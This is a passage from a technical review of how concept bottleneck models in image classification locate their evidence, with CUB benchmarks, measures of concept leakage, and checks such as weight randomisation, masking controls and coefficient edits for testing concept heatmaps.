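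To test localisation, Wittenmayer and colleagues compared the maps with the outlines of object parts. The average overlap was 44.3% when they picked the best-fitting concept separately for each image, but only 15.3% when one concept had to represent the part in all images. Both results were better than those of SALF-CBM and of the SAE by Lim and colleagues. The gap between the two figures matters to anyone who wants a reliable "wheel" map, because some concept usually fits the wheel in a given photograph, but a different one often fits it in the next. Picking the best of thousands of concepts could also inflate the 44.3% figure by chance, although the results hardly changed between dictionaries of about 4,000 and 16,000 concepts.

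CFM had a C²-score of 0.465. Raters in a study of about 900 concepts, with 92 random collections of images as controls, found more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent. The researchers excluded any rater who scored a random collection above 3 out of 5.

The smoothing probably explains part of this success, but it also makes the maps harder to interpret as evidence of what the model used. If CLIP recognises a dog by its ears, similar patches on the dog's body can take on some of the ears' features, and the "dog" map will cover the whole animal. This map fits the dog's outline well but no longer shows that CLIP relied on the ears. FaCT's pixel contributions could show this, because they are traced back through all the earlier layers to the image.

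## Checking where concept bottleneck models get their evidence

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can score "black wing" correctly without using the wing as evidence. Researchers have mostly tested this on CUB, which records the positions of each bird's body parts. Their results depend on how they looked for the evidence and on which labels the model learned from.

### Heatmaps that cover the whole bird

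*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used integrated gradients to trace concept scores back to the pixels. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the entire bird, whether the two halves of the CBM were trained together (joint training) or separately (independent training). For "leg colour", the paper tested three attribution methods, and none marked the leg.

These were a handful of example photographs, and the researchers conceded that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs. A map covering the whole bird could mean that the model used the whole bird or that the method spread the evidence too widely.

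Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, measured the distance between the most relevant pixel in each concept's map and the body part's annotated position. With layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), this distance averaged about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. A random pixel in such an image is on average about 114 pixels from the centre, so always guessing the centre might have worked about as well.

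Integrated gradients made the distance about a third longer for most body parts. The model and photographs were the same, so some of the error must come from the attribution method.

The maps for different concepts also looked alike. In one photograph, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" had almost the same score and almost the same map. Furby and colleagues concluded that the model probably used the same evidence for both. They suspected that the labels were the cause, because the usual version of CUB gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels. Male and female mallards, for example, have identical labels although they look quite different.

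### Comparing the peak with the body part

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this kind of check into a benchmark. They crop each photograph to the bird, draw the concept's heatmap, and place a box of 90 by 90 pixels around its highest point. If the annotated position of the body part lies inside the box, the map scores a hit. The benchmark score is

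$$S=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x\in I_c}h_c(x),$$

where $C$ is the number of concepts, $I_c$ is the set of images that contain concept $c$, and $h_c(x)$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

The original type of CBM scored between 11.7% and 26.2% across eight networks. The table compares it with Huang and colleagues' proposed model on five of these networks, the last two of which are transformers.

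| Network | Location score, original CBM | Location score, proposed model | Class accuracy, original CBM | Class accuracy, proposed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 22.6 | 62.8 | 77.2 | 78.6 |
| ResNet34 | 21.1 | 70.5 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 26.2 | 65.4 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 47.2 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| Swin-S | 11.7 | 42.4 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

If the cropped images measured 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, the box would cover 16% of each image. In that case, the original CBM's maps for the two transformers were no better than randomly placed boxes.

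However, the maps for the original CBMs came from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that also enlarges a coarse feature map. Enlarging can colour the wrong place, especially in transformers, so inaccurate maps may partly explain the low scores. Some evidence suggests that the model also contributed. In one photograph, the heatmap for "gray forehead" marked the bird's underside, and removing the whole head lowered the concept's probability only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

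Huang and colleagues suspect that average pooling causes the problem, because it mixes the features of all regions before the model predicts any concept. Their model instead compares 2,000 learned prototypes with each region, as ProtoPNet does, and predicts the concepts from each prototype's highest similarity. A concept's heatmap is the average of the similarity maps of its ten most important prototypes. With ResNet18, this change alone raised the location score from 22.6% to 44.6%.

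Extra training objectives raised it further, to 62.8%. One compares a deep layer with an early layer, whose features are still close to the pixels, and rewards the network when the same pairs of locations have similar features in both. Another requires the feature map to flip or rotate when the photograph does. Both should keep features aligned with the pixels they came from. The last objective makes heatmaps more similar for concepts that refer to the same body part, such as "white belly" and "striped belly", and less similar for concepts that refer to different parts.

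The training didn't use the positions of body parts, but this last objective rewards separate maps for separate parts, which probably makes hits more likely. The benchmark is therefore not a fully independent test of the proposed model. A removal experiment is more convincing. When the researchers blacked out the part a concept refers to, the model's accuracy on that concept fell significantly, as expected if the model relied on that part.

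### Changing the image instead of drawing a map

One can also check a model without heatmaps by changing part of the image and recording how the concept score changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as a minimal set of pixels sufficient to tell whether the concept is present. A model respects locality if changes outside this region don't affect the score.

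They measure this in three ways, each averaged over the concepts. Write $g_j(x)$ for the score of concept $j$ in image $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $L_j(x)$ for the concept's local region. Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that any alteration outside the region can cause:

$$\max_{x'}\ |g_j(x')-g_j(x)|\quad\text{where } x'=x \text{ on } L_j(x).$$

The altered image may look like nothing in the dataset. Locality intervention therefore compares $x$ only with other images from the dataset in which the concept has the same true value $c_j$:

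$$\max_{x'\ \text{in the dataset},\ c_j(x')=c_j(x)}\ |g_j(x')-g_j(x)| .$$

For "black wing", the other photograph also shows a different wing, so this measure can't distinguish reliance on other regions from ordinary mistakes about wings.

Locality masking measures how much a concept's score changes, on average, when the concept's own region is covered and when an unrelated concept's region is covered instead. If the model predicts the concept from its own region, the score should change a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

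Raman and colleagues first used artificial images with up to eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square chosen independently of the others. Networks with three to seven layers all learned the task perfectly, yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every network and above 0.9 in those with seven layers. Changing the image only outside a shape's position could almost reverse a seven-layer network's answer about that shape. Deeper networks had more leakage even when the researchers kept the number of parameters or the receptive field constant. Regularisation and training on deliberately altered images couldn't bring leakage below 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

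The masking results suggest a different conclusion about the seven-layer network. The table also includes a concept embedding model (CEM), a type of CBM that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. COCO contains images of everyday scenes, and its concepts here are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Images and model | Change when the concept's region is covered | Change when an unrelated region is covered |
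|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes, CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial shapes, CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| COCO, CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| CUB, CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |

On the artificial shapes, the CBM had a locality leakage of 1.000, the highest possible, but covering the right shape changed its score about ten times as much as covering another one. It evidently used the right shape in ordinary images, even though a deliberate search could find alterations that caused errors. High locality leakage therefore shows that other regions can affect the score, but not how much they do in normal use.

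On CUB, covering the right body part made almost no more difference than covering an unrelated one. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the researchers covered the tail. They suggest that such models infer the tail's colour from the head or body. On COCO, covering an unrelated object caused two thirds as much change as covering the right one.

Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs, partly because the CEM's locality leakage on the artificial shapes was only 0.724. The masking results weaken the case for this recommendation, since the CEM reacted almost equally to masking the right shape and masking an unrelated one. Its scores were stable on CUB and COCO, where they changed little, but stable scores can still be based on the wrong part of the image.

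### Concept embedding models and leakage

A CEM passes its concept vectors to the part of the model that predicts the class, and reports a score for each concept. Suppose two species with black wings both get a "black wing" score of 0.95, but their vectors differ. The model can use this difference to tell the species apart, and neither the score nor a heatmap of it would show the difference.

Researchers call this concept leakage: a concept's representation contains information that the concept's true label doesn't. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes two forms. Let $\hat C_i$ be the representation of concept $i$, $C_i$ its true label and $Y$ the class. There is task leakage if

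$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. There is inter-concept leakage if $\hat C_i$ reveals more about some other concept than $C_i$ does.

A single concept score can also leak information about the class. If a model gives "black wing" a score of 0.9 for every crow and 0.8 for every raven, the score distinguishes the two species, although the true label is "yes" for both.

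The paper that reported the whole-bird heatmaps also includes an example from knee x-rays. The researchers trained CBMs to predict the severity of a patient's arthritis from a single concept. With joint training, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, close to the 0.42 achieved with all ten concepts. Models given the concept's true value instead had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained concept scores must therefore have contained much more information about the diagnosis than the concepts themselves.

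Independent training mostly prevented this, with errors between 0.58 and 0.79. But on CUB, an independently trained model's "wing pattern" maps still covered the whole bird, so preventing leakage doesn't ensure that a score comes from the right part of the image. Conversely, a score that depends only on the wing can still leak the species if it reflects the exact shade of black.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) introduces separate scores for the two forms of leakage. It reports that CEMs have leakage between concepts as well as the task leakage that their design allows.

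### What the CUB labels can explain

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined why CBMs are so accurate on CUB. They began with the labels, which exist in two versions. For the original version, one crowd worker per photograph recorded which attributes were present. Koh and colleagues later took a majority vote within each species and assigned the result to all photographs of that species. Most CBMs learn from these species-level labels.

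The two versions agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, or 84% if we keep only the labels the worker was certain about. Some conflicts arise because a typical feature of the species is hidden in the photograph. But in about 65% of all conflicts, the worker saw a feature that the species-level label marks as absent, for instance because only a minority of the species' photographs show it.

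A model that followed the per-image labels perfectly would therefore match about 82% of the species-level labels. The CBM and the CEM in the audit reached about 95%, so they must have predicted some concepts that weren't visible, which they could do by recognising the species.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the per-image concept labels alone, without the photographs. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while reported accuracies for CBMs often exceed 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, because the labels contain errors and are binary, while an image model can detect finer differences. But the gap is large enough to raise the question of what else CBMs use.

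The researchers trained a simple linear classifier to predict the species from a model's concept scores. If the model relied only on those scores, this classifier should do about as well as the model. For the CEM, they also trained a classifier on its internal vectors. The table gives the percentage of species identified correctly.

| Model and labels | The model itself | From its concept scores | From its internal vectors |
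|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, species-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 75.0 |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 68.6 |
| CBM, species-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | – |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | – |

With per-image labels, about 15 percentage points of the CEM's accuracy came from information in its vectors that was missing from its concept scores. A list of concept contributions based on those scores would not explain this part of the decision. The CBM's gaps are smaller, and Saralajew and colleagues point out that they may partly reflect differences in how the two classifiers were trained.

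### Concept scores from small patches

The next experiment removed the need for an attribution method. Saralajew and colleagues used BagNet, a convolutional network whose receptive fields are limited to small squares, such as 33 by 33 pixels. At each location $(u,v)$, their model computes a separate feature vector $z_i(u,v)$ for every concept $i$ and compares it with a learned concept vector $p_i$. The concept score is the highest cosine similarity at any location:

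$$s_i(x)=\max_{u,v}\ \cos\big(z_i(u,v),\,p_i\big).$$

Pixels outside the winning patch can't contribute to its similarity, so the patch's position shows exactly where the score came from.

They trained the model only on concept labels, then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores. All of these results use species-level labels.

| Network | Patch width in pixels | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the scores (%) |
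|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Not restricted | 95.8 | 72 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 90.4 | 43 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 84.0 | 32 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 76.2 | 16 |

Much of the species information in ResNet50's concept scores seems to depend on image regions larger than a small patch, although switching networks may change more than the receptive field. With 33-pixel patches, the scores contain about as much species information as the per-image labels. Smaller patches also make the concepts harder to recognise, because a shape or pattern may not fit inside one.

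When the researchers also trained BagNet-33 to predict species, its concept scores became more useful for identifying the bird but described it less accurately. The accuracy of species predictions made from those scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

### Whether the peak falls on the right part

Saralajew and colleagues then used BagNet-33 to compare the position of the winning patch with that of the annotated body part. They counted a hit if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the part in a 224-pixel-wide image. A circle of that radius covers about 7% of the image. The table shows the percentage of hits.

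| Body part | Species-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

For wing concepts such as "black wing", the evidence came from near the wing in only about one in five cases with the usual labels, and in two in five with per-image labels. These figures cover only cases in which the concept was present, the wing was visible, and the model detected the concept.

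The test is harder for large parts. CUB marks a wing with a single point, so a patch at the wing's tip can count as a miss even though it shows the wing. This may explain some of the difference between heads and wings, but it can't easily explain why wing and body concepts improved with per-image labels, since the same rule applied to both versions.

A stricter test used pairs of concepts that share an attribute, such as "white belly" and "white throat", and measured how often each concept's heatmap peak was closer to its own part than to the other. This happened 51.9% of the time with species-level labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, where guessing would give 50%. Even with per-image labels, the model was poor at separating similar concepts on different parts.

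### Blurring the body part

Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts and measured how far the concept scores fell, so that they could include the CEM, which has no patch-based maps. Both models had learned from species-level labels. The researchers report the drop for the concept's own part and how much larger it was than the drop for other regions. The values in the third and fourth columns are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

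| Model | Own part blurred | Unrelated part blurred | Random region blurred | Predicted species changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 | 29.1% |
| CEM | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 19.4% |

The last column is for blurring the concept's own part. Values are comparable only within a row, because BagNet-33's scores run from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1, and the two models also used differently prepared images. The values 0.437 and 0.034 therefore don't show that one model is thirteen times as sensitive as the other.

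BagNet-33's concept scores reacted about five times as strongly to blurring the part a concept describes as to blurring a random region. But blurring an unrelated part still had about two thirds of the effect of blurring the correct one. The head explains much of this. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring any other part lowered that part's concept scores by only 0.135.

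The CEM's concept scores hardly moved. This alone doesn't prove that it ignored the body part, because even a large change in the model's internal score for a concept can have little effect on a probability close to 1. If the internal score falls from 6 to 3 before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953. The comparison within the row is more informative, since blurring the right part had almost the same effect as blurring an unrelated one. The predicted species still changed in nearly a fifth of the cases, and the concept scores alone would have done little to explain why.

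Other types of CBM may behave similarly. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tested CBMs that learn without human concept labels and found that concept scores kept 87–90% of their value after the concepts' regions were deleted from the images.

### Why the head stands in for other parts

With species-level labels, "black wing" effectively means "belongs to a species that usually has black wings". A bird's species is often easiest to recognise from its head, so the head can predict this label better than the wing.

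Suppose the training set has 100 photographs of black-winged species. The head is visible in all of them, but the wing is visible in only 70. We can compare a score that detects black wings with one that recognises these species by their heads:

| | Species-level labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the label "black wing" | 100 | 70 |
| Correct if the score comes from the wing | 70 | 100 |
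| Correct if the score comes from the head | 100 | 70 |

Under species-level labels, the wing detector is wrong on the 30 photographs in which the wing is hidden. The head detector makes no mistakes, so training favours it. Using small patches doesn't prevent this, because a small patch can show the head as easily as the wing. The same reasoning applies to "white belly" and "striped tail", so the model can end up using the head to predict the concept for every part.

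Per-image labels reverse the advantage, but the head detector is still right in 70 photographs. Labeling errors also help that detector. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which only the head is visible, although the worker who labeled it marked attributes of the body and tail. This may be why per-image labels reduced the preference for the head without removing it.

The substitution also affects users who correct the model's concept scores. If the "black wing" score actually reflects whether the bird has the head of a black-winged species, the model has learned to use that score as evidence about the species. A user who looks at the wing and changes the score is supplying information about the wing's color instead. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test such corrections, so we don't know how much harm this does in practice.

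### Cleaner labels and less correlated concepts

CBMs can learn to use the right regions if the training data encourages this. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) showed this with artificial images of three playing cards. Each concept was one card, such as the four of clubs, and the class was the type of poker hand. Every label was correct and every labelled card was visible.

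In two versions of the dataset, the 52 cards appeared in many combinations. The researchers used LRP to measure what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one. For most concepts, this was between 70% and 80%. An ordinary network with the same structure, trained without concept labels, reached 30–40%. Spreading the relevance evenly across the three cards would give 33%.

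In a third version, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards. The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only together, so the model could detect both by recognising either one. Concept accuracy was 99.99%, but most maps marked the wrong cards. The four of clubs, which appeared in two different hands, was one of the few cards the model located correctly. Accurate labels are therefore not enough to teach a model where each concept is if the concepts always occur together.

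Raman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They proved that if enough other concepts reliably predict a given concept, a model can score that concept accurately without using its region. In their experiments, training on more combinations of concepts also lowered the locality intervention measure on the artificial shapes, CUB and COCO.

The evidence from real medical images is weaker. Furby and colleagues trained CBMs on chest x-rays with labels for findings such as fluid around the lungs. When each x-ray had its own labels, the maps for different findings marked different regions, and several matched the areas radiologists had outlined. When all x-rays of a class shared the same combination of findings, the maps all marked similar regions.

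But even with separate labels for each x-ray, no finding had more than about 40% of its positive relevance inside the outlined area on average, and for "lung opacity" the shared labels did better. The researchers suggest that a model which uses one region for everything will score well on any finding in that region. The version with separate labels also had more training data, with 223,414 images compared with fewer than 45,000 for the others. Software had extracted the training labels from written reports, so some were probably wrong.

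For someone training a CBM, these results suggest labelling what is visible in each image and looking for images in which concepts that usually appear together do not. A photograph of a black-winged bird with its head hidden is useful, and so is a photograph of two similar-looking birds whose wings differ in colour. Changing the labels takes more work than changing the network, but the BagNet-33 results show that restricting the network alone can leave the evidence on the wrong part.

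### When leakage is harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga argues against trying to eliminate all concept leakage, because some of it is benign and often necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. A list is complete if the image adds almost no information about the class once the concepts are known, or $I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0$, and this is rarely the case. For example, if a dataset has no concept for scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles reliably. On CUB, removing concepts from the training set lowered accuracy more for CBMs that limit task leakage than for those that allow it.

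Critics reply that leakage makes corrections unpredictable, since changing a concept may also erase the extra information stored with it. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that this depends on how the model is trained, and proposes teaching it to predict the class well even when a user has set every concept to its correct value. The paper reports that such models can keep the extra information and still respond properly to corrections.

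Another objection is that people can't fully follow the reasoning of a model that leaks. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. Though Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model exploit misleading correlations, the reply treats this as a general problem of neural networks. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, and consider CUB's list incomplete. They ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

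Under both positions, leakage matters mainly for its effect on predictions and corrections. A heatmap also depends on where the model stores the extra information. Suppose the concept list lacks "eye ring", and the model needs that feature to distinguish two species. If it stores the eye-ring information in the "black wing" vector, a map of that vector's contribution will highlight the eye under the label "black wing". If it stores the information in a separate, unnamed part, the prediction can be just as accurate and the "black wing" map can stay on the wing. The eye then appears in a separate residual map.

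## Testing a concept heatmap before relying on it

A map labelled "black wing" may highlight a bird's head for any of three reasons, and you can't tell which from the map alone. The concept vector may not represent black wings. The map may mark pixels that don't affect the concept score. Or the vector and the map may both be right, and the model uses the head to recognise black wings.

Each fault needs a different repair. If the vector doesn't match its name, it needs better example images or another name. If the map doesn't match the model, the user should try another attribution method. If the model uses the wrong evidence, it needs different training data, because changing the map would only hide the problem.

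The following checks help tell these faults apart. Their order matters because a heatmap's close fit with an annotated wing means little until we know that it accurately reflects the model.

| Check | What a bad result suggests | What can be wrong despite a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the concept in new photographs, compared with random vectors | The vector doesn't match its name | The vector may detect something that usually accompanies the concept |
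| Randomise the network's weights | The map doesn't depend on what the network learned | The map may mark the wrong pixels |
| Hide the highlighted region, compared with random regions | The map marks the wrong pixels | The region may contain the wrong evidence |
| Hide the named part, compared with other parts | The model uses other evidence | The concept may not matter for the class |
| Change the concept's coefficient, compared with random directions | The concept hardly affects the class | The name and the map may be wrong |
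| Compare the map with annotated parts | The model uses other evidence, if the map passed the earlier checks | The match may be a coincidence |

### Detecting the concept in new photographs

The first check tests the vector on photographs that were not used to make it. With 60 example photographs and feature vectors of 2,048 numbers, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any two groups, even groups chosen at random. Accuracy on the example photographs is therefore almost no evidence that the vector represents the concept it is named after.

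We can test a concept vector on new photographs by counting how often an image with the concept scores higher than an image without it. Guessing would give 50%, but a single random vector may well reach 60% or 65%, because two groups of photographs usually differ a little in many directions. Reversing the sign of a vector that is right 35% of the time makes it right 65% of the time. A fair test therefore compares the concept vector with many random vectors, each given the sign that makes it right more often. If the concept vector were no better than the random ones, it would beat all of 99 random vectors about 1 time in 100.

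The test photographs should also separate the concept from whatever usually appears with it. A vector that responds to the heads of black-winged species instead of their wings will pass a test on ordinary bird photographs but fail on photographs of black wings where the head is out of view. Even an accurate detector can give the wrong contribution to a class, as the example with the sofa and the lamplight showed.

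### Randomising the network's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for heatmaps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting at the output, and redrew the heatmap after each step. If the heatmap barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed when researchers randomised the model's layers. Guided backpropagation, a version of gradient saliency that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, gave almost the same map however many layers they randomised. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

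After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative values had changed places. The measured similarity to the original map therefore depends on whether one keeps the signs. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before the change and 4, 3, −2 and −1 after it. The rank correlation is 0.2 with the signs and 1 without them, because the absolute values are identical. In their experiments, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

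The outline remains partly because, with a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution whatever the weights are. The map of a white handwritten digit on a black background therefore always has the digit's shape.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. They performed no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still produced plausible maps for these networks, and the researchers warned that an analyst could also mistake the integrated-gradients maps for legitimate ones.

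The results of this test can be hard to interpret. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation, but that some of its results depended on how the weights were randomised. Random filters also still respond to edges, so an accurate map of a random network can show the outline of a bird. Some similarity after randomisation is therefore expected, and it's hard to say how much should count as a failure.

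The randomisation test can rule out a heatmap method, but it can't show that the map marks the right pixels. A program that used the model's weights to generate random noise would also pass, because its map would change completely when the weights were randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed a great deal after randomisation and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which the test can't establish.

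Concept heatmaps need a small change to the procedure. A presence map depends only on the layers up to the feature map it is calculated from, so randomising the layers above leaves it unchanged, which isn't a fault. For presence maps and attributions of a concept score, the test should randomise the layers below. A contribution map should change when either set of layers is randomised.

A map can also change when the prediction doesn't. Kim and colleagues altered photographs to make each heatmap resemble that of another image while keeping the class scores almost constant. No colour value moved by more than 8 on a scale of 255. In one photograph of a goldfish, the maps from several standard methods no longer highlighted the fish. Such alterations don't arise by accident, but redrawing a map after adding a little noise to the image is still a worthwhile check.

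### Hiding regions, with two controls

The next two checks hide part of the image and measure the concept score again. Hiding any large patch can lower a score, so the result needs something to compare it with. Suppose a model gives "black wing" a score of 0.90, and we hide three regions of equal size, one at a time:

| Hidden region | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Random patch | 0.80 | 0.10 |
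| Tail | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Hiding the tail lowers the score almost as much as hiding the wing, so the score depends on the bird but hardly on the wing in particular. Of the 0.35 drop from hiding the wing, about 0.10 is what hiding any patch of this size would cause, and another 0.20 seems to come from hiding any part of the bird. Only 0.05 is specific to the wing. If we had tested only the wing and the random patch, we would have concluded that the score comes largely from the wing.

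This split assumes that the effects add up, which may not be true if the score comes from a sigmoid. Before the sigmoid, the three drops are 2.00, 0.81 and 1.79. The share specific to the wing is then about a tenth, so the conclusion holds on either scale. But the conclusion still needs more than one photograph to support it. With a hundred, we could subtract the tail's drop from the wing's in each and check whether the average difference is clearly above zero.

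The choice of region determines which fault the test can find. Hiding what the map highlights tests the map, while hiding the annotated part tests the model's evidence. If the map highlights the head, the two tests can give four results, where "large" means clearly larger than for the controls:

| Drop when we hide the highlighted head | Drop when we hide the wing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
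| Large | Small | The map is right, and the model uses the head |
| Small | Large | The map is wrong, and the model uses the wing |
| Large | Large | The model uses both, and the map leaves out the wing |
| Small | Small | The evidence is elsewhere, or the head and wing can replace each other |

In the last case, hiding both parts at once would help. If either part alone is enough to support the score, the score will fall only when both are hidden.

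Another possible explanation for the first row is that the vector represents "black head". The detection test on birds whose head and wing differ in colour can settle this, but masking can't.

Like the deletion test, these checks can produce images unlike any in the training data. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) test concept explanations by blacking out regions of retinal photographs. They acknowledge that their masks can create patterns that no real eye would show, and see this as a particular problem for small lesions and for structures that a reader interprets from their surroundings. An equal-sized control removes only some of the effect, since the same mask can matter more in one place than in another. Painting a wing black could even raise the score for "black wing". Repeating the test with a blur, or with a fill copied from the surroundings, shows whether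 the result depends on the mask.

### Average Drop, Average Increase and Average Gain

Researchers often summarise masking tests in a single number. Three common measures multiply the image by the heatmap, so that the highlighted region stays bright and the rest goes dark, and compare the class probability before and after. If image $n$ of $N$ has the probability $p_n$ in its original form and $o_n$ after masking, they are

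$$\text{Drop}=\frac1N\sum_n\frac{\max(0,\,p_n-o_n)}{p_n},\qquad
\text{Increase}=\frac1N\sum_n \mathbf 1[o_n>p_n],$$

$$\text{Gain}=\frac1N\sum_n\frac{\max(0,\,o_n-p_n)}{1-p_n}.$$

Average Drop should be low and the other two should be high, because a good map is meant to keep the evidence and remove distractions.

Poppi and colleagues showed in 2021 that the first two measures are easy to game. Their Fake-CAM gives every pixel full weight except one in the corner. The masked image is almost identical to the original, so the probability hardly drops. For many images it rises slightly, which Average Increase counts as a success. Fake-CAM therefore does well on both measures, although its map is the same for every image and every model.

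Average Increase counts every rise in probability equally, however small. Average Gain was meant to fix this by measuring the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. If the original probability is 0.80, the largest possible rise is 0.20. A useful map that raises the probability to 0.90 therefore has a gain of 50%, while Fake-CAM, raising it to 0.801, has a gain of 0.5%.

Zhang and colleagues report all three measures for their concept maps on RIVAL-10, as percentages:

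| Model | Average Drop | Average Increase | Average Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM (ResNet50) | 0.6 | 46.7 | 0.7 |
| Post-hoc CBM (transformer) | 0.6 | 65.4 | 9.7 |
| CSS | 7.3 | 34.3 | 10.5 |
| SL-CBM | 3.7 | 47.9 | 13.4 |

The post-hoc CBMs have the lowest drop, and the transformer version also has the highest increase, although its maps fit the annotated attributes worst. SL-CBM leads only on gain. The first row has almost no drop, an increase in nearly half of the images and almost no gain, as one would expect from Fake-CAM. This pattern could also come from a model whose class probability hardly changes when the image is masked. Drops are hard to compare across models because they depend on the model as well as the map.

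Average Gain also has weaknesses. It counts a rise in probability from 0.990 to 0.995 as a 50% gain, the same as a rise from 0.80 to 0.90. Average Gain also ignores every image in which the masked probability falls. All three measures use the class probability, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that a map labelled "horn" is related to horns.

### Changing the concept's coefficient

Hiding a region removes everything in it, so a more direct test of a concept's effect on the class is to leave the image alone and change how much of the concept its features contain. If the class score is $w_c\cdot a$, adding $t$ times a concept direction $s$ of length 1 to the features $a$ changes the score by $t\,(w_c\cdot s)$.

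This formula also shows that even a direction with little effect on the score can reverse a decision if the step is long enough, so a reversal alone is weak evidence that the concept matters. Suppose the score has to rise by 5 to change the prediction. If $w_c\cdot s$ is 0.5, a step of 10 is enough. A random direction with a value of 0.05 can do the same with a step of 100. We therefore need to compare steps of equal length and keep them within the range that occurs in real images.

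Vanian and colleagues tried such changes on their detector of manipulated faces. They split the features of each image into a base, in which all 16 concepts are at their thresholds, and a coefficient for each concept, which gives the concept's distance from that base. They then combined the base from one image with all the coefficients from another. In 87.34% of cases, the detector gave the combination the same label as the image the coefficients came from.

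The baseline for this 87% figure is probably well above zero. Real faces made up about 22% of the test images. If the pairs were a random sample and the detector was mostly right, the two images in a pair would already have the same label about 66% of the time. The exchange clearly adds something, but less than 87 percentage points. Vanian and colleagues also chose the number of concepts partly by how well this test worked.

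A larger problem is that they exchanged all 16 coefficients at once. About 25 directions captured more than 90% of the variation in this layer, so the exchange may have replaced much of the detector's information about the face. Exchanging the coefficients of 16 other directions from the same space might have had nearly the same effect, but the study reports no such control. The result supports the claim that the concepts together carry the evidence for "real" or "fake", but it can't show that "fake-mouth" does what its name implies.

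In a second test, the researchers added or removed selected concepts to correct the detector's mistakes, and succeeded in 99.8% of cases. Because they chose the changes to produce the correct label, this shows that the concepts can control the output, but not that they caused the original mistakes.

The most informative experiment changed the concepts one after another. For a face that the detector called fake, removing "fake-mouth" and "fake-skin" and adding "real-eyes" moved the scores step by step until the label changed. The amounts added or removed came from the upper and lower ends of the range in real images, which keeps the changes realistic. On 20 images, half of which the detector had misclassified, the average scores moved in the expected direction. This is only moderate evidence, because the test used so few images and had no random directions for comparison.

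One of the 16 concepts shows why a coefficient test should be used alongside the other tests. Its sensitivity score for "real" was 0.98, among the highest of all, so adding it to an image would push the detector strongly towards "real". But the researchers couldn't name the concept, and it wasn't active in any training or test image, so it couldn't explain any of the detector's decisions on those images.

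### Comparing the map with annotated parts

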